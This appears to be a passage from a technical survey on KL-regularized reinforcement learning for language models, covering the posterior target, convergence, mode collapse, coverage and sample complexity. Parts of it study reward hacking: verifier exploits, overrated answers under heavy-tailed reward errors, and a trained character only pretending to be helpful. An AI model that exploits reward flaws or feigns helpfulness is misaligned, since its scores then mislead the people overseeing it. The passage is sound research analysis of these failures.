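The formula for the target goes part of the way toward explaining it. Suppose the rewards of the reference policy's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Multiplying that distribution by exp(r/β) and rescaling it moves its mean up by σ²/β and leaves its width alone, at a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²). Eliminating β gives

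gain in expected reward = σ·√(2·KL(π*‖π₀))

For other distributions this holds approximately when the update is small. In the three-answer example, it predicts a gain of 0.19 at β = 2 (the true gain is 0.20) and 0.85 at β = 0.5 (the true gain is 1.03). So a square-root law can hold across the targets for different values of β. But Bai and colleagues saw it within training runs, and a partly trained policy need not be the target for any β.

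### Luck and ignorance

The optimality event comes from control as inference, a framework that Levine set out in a 2018 tutorial. The framework attaches such an event to every step of a decision process and infers which actions were probably taken, given that all the events occurred. Language models are an unusually easy case because the chosen token is always the token that appears. When chance outside the model affects the outcome, conditioning on success leads to strange choices of action.

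Suppose a model can answer from memory for a reward of 1, or use an unreliable search tool that gives a reward of 3 one time in five and 0 otherwise. The reference policy chooses each option half the time, and β = 1. Searching has the lower average reward, 0.6, but exp(r) averages 4.8 after a search and 2.7 without one, so the posterior probability of searching is 64%. Under the posterior, the tool also succeeds in 83% of searches, because conditioning on a good outcome changes the probability of everything that led to it, including whether the tool worked. Korbak calls this an optimism bias, in which the agent acts as though the tool were more reliable than it is. A policy can change only how often it searches, so the KL-regularized optimum takes the tool's reliability as given and searches 40% of the time. Levine's tutorial makes the same correction by holding the environment's behaviour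 fixed during inference. The result is the best approximation to the posterior that the agent can reach through its own choices.

The framework also leaves out the agent's uncertainty about its environment. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, by O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, argues that an uncertain agent must consider how its actions affect what it will learn as well as the reward it will receive. The paper shows that the popular version of reinforcement learning as inference, which ignores the effect on learning, can perform poorly on very basic problems. A small modification fixes this, and the paper connects the resulting algorithm to Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one hypothesis from its beliefs and acts as if it were true. Thompson sampling's randomness reflects what the agent doesn't know and shrinks as the agent learns, whereas the KL-regularized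 target would stay random even if the agent knew every reward.

For language models, this objection applies more to training than to the target. The formula takes the reward of every answer as given, including answers no one has sampled, but a training run has to find those answers before it can use their rewards.

### Whether anyone wants the posterior

The comments under the forum version of Korbak and colleagues' paper are mostly about whether the posterior is worth having. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, accepted the separation of modelling from inference but thought that the goal should often be a policy with no randomness, because the model should give the answer that looks best given its beliefs. If a developer wants ten different attempts at a problem, each attempt can be rewarded for working given that the earlier ones failed. Staying near the distribution of web text seemed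 to him more like a hack, useful in practice because it keeps the policy exploring and slows its movement enough for the reward model to keep up.

Kirk, a doctoral student working on reinforcement learning, likewise called the penalty an "optimisation hack". Kirk also disputed the claim that one wouldn't want a model to produce only the best answer, arguing that if variety matters, it should be in the objective.

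Korbak replied that a Bayesian shouldn't trust the reward model blindly. Web text may already roughly match human preferences and need only a slight adjustment. The reward model then has to be accurate only on text that resembles web text, which is far easier than being accurate on everything. Another commenter went further, arguing that if people will never be able to give good feedback on a goal like telling the truth, staying close to existing data is an important protection. The commenter added that if the aim is to predict the world well, staying close is principled in its own right, because the feedback only selects the part of the predictor's distribution that one wants.

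Kirk also asked what happens when the model queries a search engine or talks with a person during training, because the goal then seems to be an optimal policy rather than a model of text. Korbak agreed that a decision-maker should arguably collapse onto the best action in each situation, and attributed the disagreement to different views of what a language model is for. That seems right, since the mathematics shows that the penalized objective has a posterior as its optimum but can't show that a posterior is better than the best answer. Christiano's position is strongest when the reward is trustworthy, as with a sound proof checker, and Korbak's is strongest when the reward is not.

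### Conditioning a predictive model

Pretraining produces a model that predicts text. If later training only conditions that model, the finished system still predicts text, but from situations in which the reward would be high. Hubinger and colleagues call this the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, and contrast it with the possibility that training produces something else, such as an agent pursuing goals. They note that if Korbak and colleagues' result held in practice, a KL penalty would be an effective way to make the hypothesis true.

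Korbak distinguishes the theorem that the optimum is a posterior from the stronger, empirical claim that the models developers actually train are best seen as conditional models. The empirical claim requires training to come close to its optimum. It also concerns behaviour on prompts outside the training set, which the objective does not cover.

Even if the hypothesis is true, it may be hard to tell which condition training has imposed. Rewarding a model when a cat appears in a camera frame clearly corresponds to conditioning on a cat being there. But rewarding it for images that people find beautiful could correspond to conditioning on a more beautiful world, on a particular rater's tastes, or on a person who wants the rater's approval. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a helpfulness reward, which fits both "This is a very helpful AI" and "This is an AI pretending to be helpful".

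We can treat the reference policy as a mixture of characters, each with its own way of answering. Reweighting this mixture gives another mixture, in which each character's weight is multiplied by a factor proportional to the average of exp(r/β) over that character's answers. Suppose the helpful AI and the pretender each answer correctly 90% of the time, an ordinary author answers correctly 20% of the time, and β ≈ 0.23 as before.

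| Character | Weight in the reference policy | Weight after one prompt | Weight after ten prompts, if one character answers all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful AI | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.83 |
| AI pretending to be helpful | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Ordinary author | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.00 |

The helpful AI stays five times as probable as the pretender throughout, because both earn the same reward. Their ratio therefore comes entirely from pretraining. The difference between them could matter a great deal on a prompt where the pretender would behave badly.

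The last column also depends on the assumption that a single character lies behind all the answers, which isn't part of the formula. Without this assumption, evidence doesn't accumulate across prompts, because the objective scores each prompt separately. The exact target on every training prompt has the weights in the third column, however many prompts there are. A network that uses the same parameters for every prompt might behave as if the assumption were true, but that would result from how networks generalize, not from KL-regularized optimization.

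### When the reward is wrong

Korbak's thesis defends the prior as a safety constraint, on the grounds that developers can never be certain they have the right reward, while human text contains a lot of implicit information about what people want. Staying close to that text could keep a model's behaviour understandable and stop it from doing things no human would think of.

The prior protects against a faulty verifier only on problems where the reference policy produces correct answers more often than wrong answers that exploit the flaw. Suppose one answer in a million from the reference policy is an exploit and one in ten is correct. Both kinds get a reward of 1, so the target preserves their odds at any β, and exploits make up only one success in 100,000. On a much harder problem, where only one answer in ten million is correct, exploits are ten times as common as correct answers and make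 up 91% of the successes under the target.

A limit on the KL divergence alone guarantees less. Raising a success rate from 0.1 to 0.9 requires 1.76 nats, which is also enough to raise a one-in-a-million behaviour to a probability of 16%. Even 0.1 nats is enough to raise it to about 1%.

Learned rewards have no built-in upper limit, and their errors can be very large. In 2024, Thomas Kwa and colleagues showed that the outcome depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Suppose the reward model's error has a heavy tail, exceeding M with probability 1/M². A policy could then behave exactly like the reference policy except that, one time in 10,000, it gives an answer overrated by at least a million. Its average reward rises by at least 100, at a KL divergence of only 0.0017 nats, but its answers are no better than before. Raising the threshold M gives larger gains at smaller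 divergences, so the objective has no maximum. Z is infinite, and the formula for the target doesn't apply. Capping the length of answers makes Z finite again, but the most overrated answers can still account for most of its value.

With normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1, by contrast, the square-root law implies that a gain of 100 from errors alone would require a KL divergence of 5,000 nats. Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors have light tails and are independent of true quality, weakening the penalty can improve true quality without limit. The reward models they measured were consistent with light tails, though they warned that future sources of reward might not be. When the tail is heavy, replacing the penalty with strict conditioning wouldn't help, because selecting answers with extremely high scores also selects the largest errors.

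Michael Cohen and colleagues raised a different problem the same year, with the prior itself. The reference policy is a predictor of what people write, not a trusted person, and in an unfamiliar situation a good predictor gives some probability to several things a person might do. Suppose a careful engineer would never skip a safety check, but the predictor gives a 1% chance to the hypothesis that in this new situation the engineer would skip every one. Skipping the first check adds log 100 ≈ 4.6 nats to the policy's KL divergence from the predictor. After that, the predictor gives further skips a high probability, so skipping the next thousand checks adds almost nothing. The divergence from the engineer's own behavior would have been infinite from the first skipped check. Cohen and colleagues thought the systems of the time were too weak to show this failure in full, but a fine-tuning experiment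 gave them some evidence that it was relevant in practice. As a theoretical alternative, they proposed replacing the rule "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

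## Does the route matter when gradients are exact?

Training is easiest to analyse when there is a finite list of possible answers, one adjustable number for each, and a gradient that is exact, not estimated from samples. In this setting, training with any KL penalty above zero ends at the target wherever it starts. The route still matters if training stops early. With one kind of gradient, training passes only through the targets for larger values of β. The ordinary policy gradient favours whichever correct answer was already most common, and the penalty undoes this only slowly.

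### One end point

The adjustable numbers are logits, written θ(y), and a softmax turns them into probabilities:

π(y) = exp(θ(y))/Σ exp(θ(y′))

The objective J is concave in the probabilities, because the expected reward is linear in them and the KL penalty makes J curve downward in every direction. J therefore has only one peak. But training changes the logits, and J is not concave in those. Suppose there is one correct answer with reward 1 and one wrong answer with reward 0, and no penalty. Raising the correct answer's logit from 4 below the wrong one's to 2 below adds 0.10 to the expected reward. Raising it by another 2, so that the logits are equal, adds 0.38. If J were concave in the logits, the second increase would add no more than the first.

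Objectives that are not concave often have false peaks where training can get stuck. This one has none, as its gradient shows. Let m(y) be the modified reward from earlier, r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)), whose average over the policy's answers is J. Then

∂J/∂θ(y) = π(y)·[m(y) − J(π)]

A softmax with finite logits gives every answer a positive probability, so the gradient is zero only when all answers have the same modified reward. This is true only at the target, so the target is the only stationary point, although training can become very slow where π(y) is small.

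### How long convergence takes

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) derived convergence rates for rewards between 0 and 1 in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*. Without a penalty, the shortfall in expected reward after t steps is at most 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability of the best answer during the run. They proved that the 1/t rate cannot be improved. Adding an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, makes the error shrink exponentially. This bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy, and adding β·log π₀(y) to the reward extends the argument to any other reference policy, with different constants.

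With the bonus, the guaranteed convergence rate is proportional to the smallest probability that any answer has during training. If that probability is one in a million, the theorem may guarantee only that the error falls by a factor of e every 500,000 steps.

A poor starting point can delay training for a long time even with three answers. In an example by Mei and colleagues, the rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, with no penalty. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy is close to optimal after 100 steps. Swapping the first two probabilities raises this to more than 7,000 steps. The second-best answer then starts out five times as likely as the best one, so its logit rises faster, and the policy almost settles on it before the best answer recovers.

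*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a problem in which the starting model gives the best answer at least one time in six, so a handful of samples would normally include it. Training with exact gradients raises the expected reward at every step but makes the best answer exponentially rare. The gradient for that answer shrinks along with its probability, and training stalls. The number of steps needed to get within ε of the best reward grows exponentially in 1/√ε. A KL penalty to the starting model doesn't help, because a penalty strong enough to prevent the collapse would also keep the optimum of the penalized objective more than ε below the best reward.

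This doesn't contradict the convergence theorems, because the end point is the same. But a run could take far longer to reach it than anyone would wait. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) proved in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* that the delay can be even longer in problems with many successive decisions.

### The natural gradient

The factor π(y) in the gradient causes these delays, and a different measure of distance removes it. An ordinary gradient step looks for the largest gain from a given change in the logits. A natural gradient step looks for the largest gain from a given change in the distribution, measured approximately by KL divergence. In the table of answers, this amounts to dividing each logit's gradient by π(y), which leaves

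dθ(y)/dt = m(y) − J(π)

where t is training time, the number of steps multiplied by the step size. A rare answer's logit now moves as readily as a common one's.

*Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (Cen, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) proves that the largest error in any answer's log-probability then shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηβ per step, up to an initial factor of 2. This holds for any step size η up to 1/β and does not depend on the number of answers. With β = 0.1 and η = 0.1, the error halves about every 69 steps. The proof is for the entropy bonus, and the same change of reward extends it to the KL penalty. *A Fisher-Rao gradient flow for entropy-regularised Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (Kerimkulov, Leahy and colleagues, 2023) shows exponential convergence for a continuous-time version that also covers continuous states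 and actions.

At the largest step size, η = 1/β, a single step reaches the target exactly. But computing the exact natural gradient requires the reward of every answer, including those the policy almost never gives, and anyone who knew all those rewards could write down the target directly from the formula.

### Stopping early on the natural-gradient path

Training runs usually end when the budget runs out or a test score stops improving, so it matters what the policy looks like before convergence. For the natural gradient, this has an exact solution. Let g(y) = log(π(y)/π₀(y)), which is zero for every answer at the start. Apart from a term that is the same for all answers and affects only the normalizer, the flow becomes

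dg(y)/dt = r(y) − β·g(y)

Each answer's log-ratio rises toward r(y)/β, and the pull of the penalty grows as it gets closer. The solution is

log(π(y)/π₀(y)) = (r(y)/β)·(1 − e^(−βt)) + constant

This has the same form as the target, with a smaller multiplier on the reward. A policy that stops at time t is therefore the exact target for a larger penalty coefficient:

effective β = β/(1 − e^(−βt))

The same flow appears in statistics as a way of sampling from a posterior. *Sampling via Gradient Flows in the Space of Probability Measures* (2023) proves that the flow converges exponentially at a rate that doesn't depend on the posterior's shape. In reinforcement learning terms, the policy at time t is a weighted geometric average of the reference policy and the target, with weight e^(−βt) on the reference policy.

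The table gives the multiplier on the reward, which is 1 divided by the effective β. At a multiplier of 100, a correct answer has gained 100 nats of log-odds over a wrong one.

| β | t = 10 | t = 100 | t = 1,000 | Full convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.3 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 9.5 | 63 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 95 | 632 | 1,000 |
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | no limit |

With β = 0.001 and t = 100, the multiplier is about 95. It would be 1,000 at the optimum, and 100 after the same training time with no penalty. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the stopping time. In general, β determines the policy when βt is much larger than 1, and the stopping time determines it when βt is much smaller than 1.

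The auditor in the earlier example, who wants to predict a model from its starting point and its reward, needs only one more number, the multiplier, to account for the route. Two runs with different penalties and stopping times produce the same policy if their multipliers match, and neither run changes the odds between equally rewarded answers.

On this path, the Bayesian interpretation also applies during training. A policy stopped at time t is the posterior for part of the evidence, with the likelihood raised to the power 1 − e^(−βt). This exponent reaches one half at t = (log 2)/β, or about 693 when β = 0.001. The square-root law relating reward to divergence, derived earlier for a family of targets with normally distributed rewards, then also holds within a single run.

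### The ordinary gradient changes the odds

The ordinary gradient keeps the factor π(y), and this takes the policy off the family of targets. Suppose a prompt has two correct answers with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, and a wrong one with probability 0.6. There is no penalty, the reward is 1 or 0, and p is the current success rate. A correct answer's logit then changes at the rate

dθ(y)/dt = π(y)·(1 − p)

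The answer with probability 0.3 initially gains three times as fast as the other, although both are equally correct. Its lead grows as it becomes more common.

Two quantities stay constant during this process, and together they determine the path without any simulation. One is the sum of all the logits, because the gradients add up to zero. The other is the difference between exp(−θ) for the two correct answers. To see why, differentiate exp(−θ(y)) for a correct answer:

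d/dt exp(−θ(y)) = −exp(−θ(y))·π(y)·(1 − p) = −(1 − p)/S

Substituting π(y) = exp(θ(y))/S, where S is the sum of exp(θ) over all answers, cancels the exponential. The result is the same for both correct answers, so the difference between them cannot change.

Let a, b and w stand for exp(θ) of the common correct answer, the rarer correct answer and the wrong answer. Starting them at 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 fixes both constants:

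a·b·w = 0.018 and 1/b − 1/a = 10 − 3.33 = 6.67

When errors have fallen to 1%, w = (a + b)/99. Solving the three equations gives a ≈ 3.45 and b ≈ 0.144, so the odds between the correct answers have risen from 3:1 to about 24:1.

| Error rate | Common correct answer | Rarer correct answer | Odds between them | Rarer correct answer under the natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (start) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 | 0.10 |
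| 30% | 0.58 | 0.12 | 4.6 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 0.23 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.04 | 24 | 0.25 |
| 0.01% | 0.996 | 0.004 | 232 | 0.25 |

The rarer correct answer gains probability at first, while both correct answers are taking it from the wrong one. It then loses nearly all its probability to the other correct answer. The odds favoring the more common correct answer grow without limit, in proportion to √t late in training, while errors fall in proportion to 1/t. The natural gradient keeps these odds at 3 to 1 throughout and approaches the filtered model, which gives the two answers probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25.

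*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) shows that under the ordinary gradient, the log-odds of two answers change at a rate equal to the difference between their values of π(y)·(r(y) − average reward). Its conclusion that maximizing expected reward inevitably leads to collapse, whatever the optimizer or regularization, is too strong. The natural gradient maximizes the same expected reward without changing the odds between answers with equal reward, and a KL penalty changes the objective so that collapse is no longer optimal. The proof does show that collapse can happen without poor exploration or sampling noise.

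To fix this, they divide each reward by the answer's current probability, which cancels the factor π(y). With right-or-wrong rewards, the resulting policy can end up giving all correct answers equal probability. This preserves variety but loses the reference policy's relative probabilities for those answers, which the filtered model keeps.

The same pattern appears when training uses samples. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a small experiment on a task with three correct tokens. It used GRPO, a widely used policy-gradient method that scores each answer against others to the same prompt. Total correctness stayed high, but variety among the correct tokens collapsed, and faster when their starting probabilities were more unequal.

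Collapse requires the probability of the more common correct answer to grow by a larger factor than that of the less common one, as it does under the ordinary gradient. A larger absolute gain is not enough. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes as a bias the finding that a correct answer gains probability in proportion to its starting probability, but exactly proportional gains would leave the odds between correct answers unchanged. In the example, the filtered model adds 0.45 to one answer's probability and 0.15 to the other's, and the ratio between them is still 3 to 1.

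### What the penalty repairs, and how fast

With a positive β, the ordinary gradient must eventually return the odds to 3 to 1, because it can stop only at the target. But the penalty acts late. When β = 0.001 and errors have fallen to 1%, the reward still increases the log-odds between the two correct answers by 0.0091 per unit of training time, while the penalty reduces them by only 0.0002, so the odds continue to widen well beyond 24 to 1.

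Once errors are negligible, the excess log-odds shrink at a rate of 2β·π(y₁)·π(y₂), where y₁ and y₂ are the two correct answers. Under the natural gradient, the rate is β. At odds of 24 to 1, the ordinary gradient is therefore about 13 times slower, and it is slower still at more lopsided odds. With β = 0.001, the shrinkage would begin on a timescale of roughly 13,000 units of time, whereas errors fell to 1% in about 60. A developer who stops training when accuracy levels off would see almost none of it.

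Stopping early under the natural gradient therefore produces a milder version of the same update. Under the ordinary gradient, it can produce a policy that is not the target for any β. Such a policy could have nearly the same accuracy as the optimum but a very different mix of correct answers. A stronger penalty reduces the problem. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that small trained networks kept the original log-odds nearly intact with a sufficient penalty and collapsed onto single tokens without one.

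### An update that runs out

The forum essay *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, by Alex Turner and Michael Einhorn, attributes the endless "wedding" updates described earlier to a fluctuating baseline. A model continues "We had a" with either "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for a reward of 0.5. The baseline is a running estimate of the average reward. Every "party" lowers it, so the next "wedding" earns more than the baseline and its logit rises again.

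Turner's alternative compares the reward with a prediction for the continuation the model sampled. Once the prediction for "wedding" reaches its reward of 1, sampling "wedding" again produces no update. In a simple table of answers with equal starting probabilities, the policy settles at 62% "wedding". The final distribution is proportional to π₀(y)·exp(r(y)), which is exactly the KL-regularized target at β = 1, although the update contains no KL penalty.

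Commenters objected that the fluctuating estimate was not the real cause of collapse, and one blamed insufficient exploration. The exact-gradient case suggests that collapse requires neither. Even when the true average reward and the rewards of both answers are known, the gap between the two logits grows without limit, because making "wedding" more likely always raises the expected reward. The gap grows slowly, roughly as the logarithm of training time, but the essay is right that nothing in the unpenalized update stops it.

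Turner's update was less successful with a neural network. Einhorn trained a three-layer transformer to play a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update moves the policy, quickly found the best strategy, which was to alternate between cooperating and defecting. Turner's update produced mixed strategies that differed between trials and drifted over time. Turner and Einhorn were inclined to think the strategies were drifting toward uniform choice, which would mean that the network was losing what it had learned from the reward. Turner later added that evidence had persuaded him that RLHF was less responsible for collapse in language models than he had believed when writing the essay.

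### Early stopping in experiments

The best-known experimental comparison of penalties and stopping times predates most of this theory. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far a policy can be optimized against an imperfect reward model before its answers get worse. Human judgments were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's preference labels, optimized policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point.

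"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" varied the KL penalty in PPO training and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made the score level off earlier along the same curve, which the paper compared to early stopping. It warned that the result could be sensitive to other training settings.

On the natural-gradient path, a penalty and a stopping time would be exactly equivalent, since each only sets the multiplier. The PPO runs didn't follow that path exactly. At a given divergence, runs with a penalty reached a higher proxy reward than runs without one, which could not happen on the natural-gradient path, where every point has the highest reward possible for its divergence. It can happen with the ordinary gradient, which can make changes that increase divergence but not reward. In the example with two correct answers, the unpenalized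 policy with 1% errors is 1.02 nats from the reference policy, while the target with the same accuracy is only 0.86 nats away.

Gao and colleagues also compared PPO with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the starting model and keeps the highest-scoring one. PPO moved much further from the starting model for the same improvement. They concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much different methods optimize, since a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward.

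The formula for the target helps explain the difference. Let F(y) be the fraction of the starting model's answers that score below y. If ties are negligible, best-of-n gives answer y a probability proportional to π₀(y)·F(y)^(n−1), which is the exact target for the reward log F(y) with β = 1/(n − 1). Best-of-n is also close to the best possible policy for the original reward at the same divergence. With normally distributed rewards, the best of 1,000 answers is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, at a divergence of 5.9 nats. The most any policy could gain at that divergence is 3.44 standard deviations. Since PPO did clearly worse than best-of-n at equal divergence, its policies must have been some distance from the family of targets.

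They also found that without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of PPO steps. The natural gradient would produce the same growth if rewards were normally distributed. This is weak evidence that PPO resembles the natural gradient, because divergence grows quadratically at the start of almost any smooth path.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the functional form fitted to PPO's curves also describes methods that learn directly from preference pairs without training a separate reward model. A simpler quadratic curve fitted about equally well, so the exact form is probably weak evidence about the mechanism.

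Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, addressed a question that the original experiments had left unclear, namely how the useful amount of optimization depends on the amount of preference data. In their model, true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With a KL budget of K nats and M comparisons, of which a fraction p bears on any given prompt, the gain in true reward is at most about

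σ·√(2·min(K, log(pM)))

The first limit is the square-root law again, which here bounds every policy, and the second comes from the data. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation, both for best-of-n and for directly reweighting the starting model's answers. Both methods stay on a family of targets. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the KL budget in proportion to log(pM), so doubling the useful divergence requires squaring the number of relevant comparisons. On the natural-gradient path, a developer could meet this budget equally well by choosing β or by choosing when to stop.

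## What changes when training sees only finitely many samples?

With exact gradients, every answer influences every update, however rare it is, but a real run learns only from the answers it samples. The formula for the target does not depend on which answers are sampled, so the target can put nearly all its probability on an answer that is never sampled during training.

### A one-in-a-billion answer

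Suppose a prompt's one correct answer earns reward 1 and every other answer earns 0. The reference policy gives the correct answer a probability of one in a billion, and β = 0.04. The factor exp(1/β) is then exp(25), or about 72 billion, so the correct answer has a weight of about 72 and the wrong answers together have a weight of about 1. The target therefore gives the correct answer a probability of 72/73, or about 98.6%.

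On-policy training starts by sampling from the reference policy π₀, which produces the correct answer once in a billion draws on average. A run that draws a million answers to this prompt has a 0.1% chance of finding it. Until the correct answer is sampled, every reward is 0, and the penalty has no effect because the policy has not moved from π₀. J therefore stays near 0, while its maximum is 0.17.

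The natural gradient doesn't help. A sampled version would offset the correct answer's rarity by giving it a billion times the usual weight when it appeared. The updates would be right on average, but almost none of them would include the correct answer, because it would so rarely be sampled.

If a single rare answer earns r and the rest earn 0, its log-odds under the target are approximately

r/β − log(1/π₀(y))

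The target therefore gives it more than half the probability when r/β exceeds log(1/π₀(y)). In the example, 25 exceeds 20.7. A run that draws n answers will probably miss an answer whose probability is well below 1/n. The target thus favours an answer that training is likely to miss when

log n < log(1/π₀(y)) < r/β

With 1,000 draws, β = 0.04 and a reward of 1, this range runs from one in a thousand down to one in 72 billion. It disappears only if β is at least 1/log 1,000, or about 0.145. When several answers are correct, their total probability replaces π₀(y).

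Raising β narrows the range by making the target less ambitious:

| β | Target probability of the one-in-a-billion answer | Shortfall of the untrained policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00002 | 0.000002 |
| 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| 0.04 | 0.986 | 0.17 |
| 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.59 |

At β = 0.1, the untrained policy is already almost optimal, even though it essentially never answers correctly.

### Coverage

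Coverage is the extent to which the reference policy produces the answers that the target favours. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure it by the coefficient

C = max π*(y)/π₀(y)

where the maximum is over all prompts and answers. A small C means good coverage. With a right-or-wrong reward, the ratio for a correct answer is s/p, the target's success rate divided by the reference policy's. At small β this is about 1/p, as Huang and colleagues note in *GIST*, which is also the average number of draws per correct answer. In the example above, C is 986 million.

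Some training methods sample from the current policy and learn from the results. Foster and colleagues cite a proof that one such method, an online form of direct preference optimization, can need on the order of min(C, exp(R/β)) rewarded samples, where R is the largest possible reward. More deliberate exploration can reduce this number. For example, an algorithm might generate many answers, discard those that resemble answers it has already scored, and score only the rest.

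But the algorithm still has to generate the answers, and Foster and colleagues prove that this can take a lot of computation when the base model has poor coverage. In their worst case, one hidden answer earns a high reward. An algorithm can sample from the base model until that answer appears, or search for weights that make the answer likely, but the number of attempts in that search grows exponentially with the dimension of the weights. Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, needs few reward checks, and its computation grows polynomially with C.

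The theorem covers policies whose log-probabilities, relative to the reference policy, are linear in a fixed set of features. It also assumes that some setting of the weights gives the target exactly. Real networks satisfy neither condition exactly, although a network does have the linear form if only its last layer is trainable.

Working token by token can greatly improve coverage. If a correct answer has 30 tokens and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of about one in a billion, but no single step requires more than doubling a token's probability. Foster and colleagues show that an algorithm can rely on coverage of tokens instead of whole answers if it can learn the soft values of prefixes from suitable features. Without information about which prefixes are promising, the algorithm must still find the whole answer by chance.

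### How many samples the target requires

Theorists usually study this question with contextual bandits, in which a learner repeatedly receives a prompt, chooses an answer and observes a reward. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) formulated RLHF as a contextual bandit with a reverse KL penalty. Getting within ε of the maximum of J still took a number of samples proportional to 1/ε², as it does without the penalty.

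Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, showed that the penalty makes the problem easier. Their algorithm samples from the reference policy, estimates the reward function, and forms the target for that estimate. It then samples from this intermediate policy and estimates the rewards again. The number of samples it needs is proportional to

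D²/β² + 1/(βε)

with a further factor for the size of the class of possible reward functions. D² is another measure of coverage. It compares how much two candidate reward functions can disagree on any one answer with how much they disagree, on average, on the reference policy's answers.

The improvement comes from the curvature of J around its maximum. In the earlier two-answer example with β = 0.5, overestimating the correct answer's reward by 0.1 shifts the policy's log-odds by 0.2 and lowers J by 0.0025. Halving the error cuts this loss to a quarter. The squared error of an estimate typically falls as 1/n with n samples, so the loss does too. Without the KL penalty, a small error can switch the policy entirely from one answer to another, and the loss can be as large as the error itself, which falls only as 1/√n.

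For ε = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the second term is 10,000, compared with 1,000,000 for 1/ε². When β is as small as ε, the advantage disappears. Zhao and colleagues also proved a lower bound that matches their result when ε is small.

The gain depends on good coverage. If two reward functions differ only on the one-in-a-billion answer, D² is a billion and the first term dominates. The analysis also assumes bounded rewards, a known class of functions that contains the true reward, and the ability to sample from the exact target for any estimated reward. If training uses preference comparisons instead of numerical rewards, the bound has an extra factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

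Later work measures regret, the total shortfall over T rounds of learning. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reduced its growth from about √T to log T by using optimism, which adds a bonus to the estimated reward of answers the learner knows little about. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) established that regret for K unrelated answers is roughly K·log T/β when the penalty is strong and √(KT) once β falls below about √(K/T).

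For language, K is enormous. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token answers. A useful guarantee therefore has to assume that the reward of one answer gives information about the rewards of others.

A strong penalty can also make the bonus unnecessary. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, analysed a learner that simply samples from the target for its current reward estimates. With rewards between 0 and 1, the probabilities that any two such targets assign to the same answer differ by a factor of at most exp(2/β), so data from earlier policies remain informative about later ones. Their regret bound contains the same factor, which is about 7 at β = 1 but about 5 × 10²¹ at β = 0.04, too large for the bound to be useful.

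A small simulation by Wang and colleagues is consistent with this upper bound, which doesn't itself prove that plain sampling fails at small β. With three prompts, three answers and 5,000 rounds, plain sampling had lower regret than optimism under strong and moderate penalties, but higher regret under weak ones.

All these results measure success by the penalized objective. A larger β makes that objective's optimum easier to learn but lowers the reward the optimum earns. Ji and colleagues caution that an algorithm with very low regret on the penalized objective may do poorly on reward alone.

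### When sampled rewards barely vary

A sampled answer helps training only if its reward differs from those of other answers. If nearly all likely answers get the same reward, nearly every sample has a reward close to the baseline, so it barely changes the policy.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) turned this into a bound in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. The size of the expected-reward gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times σ^(2/3), where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the current policy. The constant depends on the answer length and the network. The gradient can therefore vanish on a prompt where the model does badly, if all its answers get the same low reward. The bound applies to the exact gradient, so drawing more samples improves the estimate of the gradient but does not make the gradient larger.

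In tests with GPT-2 and T5, three of seven text-generation datasets contained many prompts with low average reward and almost no variation in reward. Reinforcement learning had little effect on these prompts, and raising the learning rate or adding an entropy bonus wasn't enough to fix the problem. Supervised fine-tuning helped because it supplies good answers, so the model doesn't have to produce them itself first. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on 1% of the inputs reached 96% of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on all of them.

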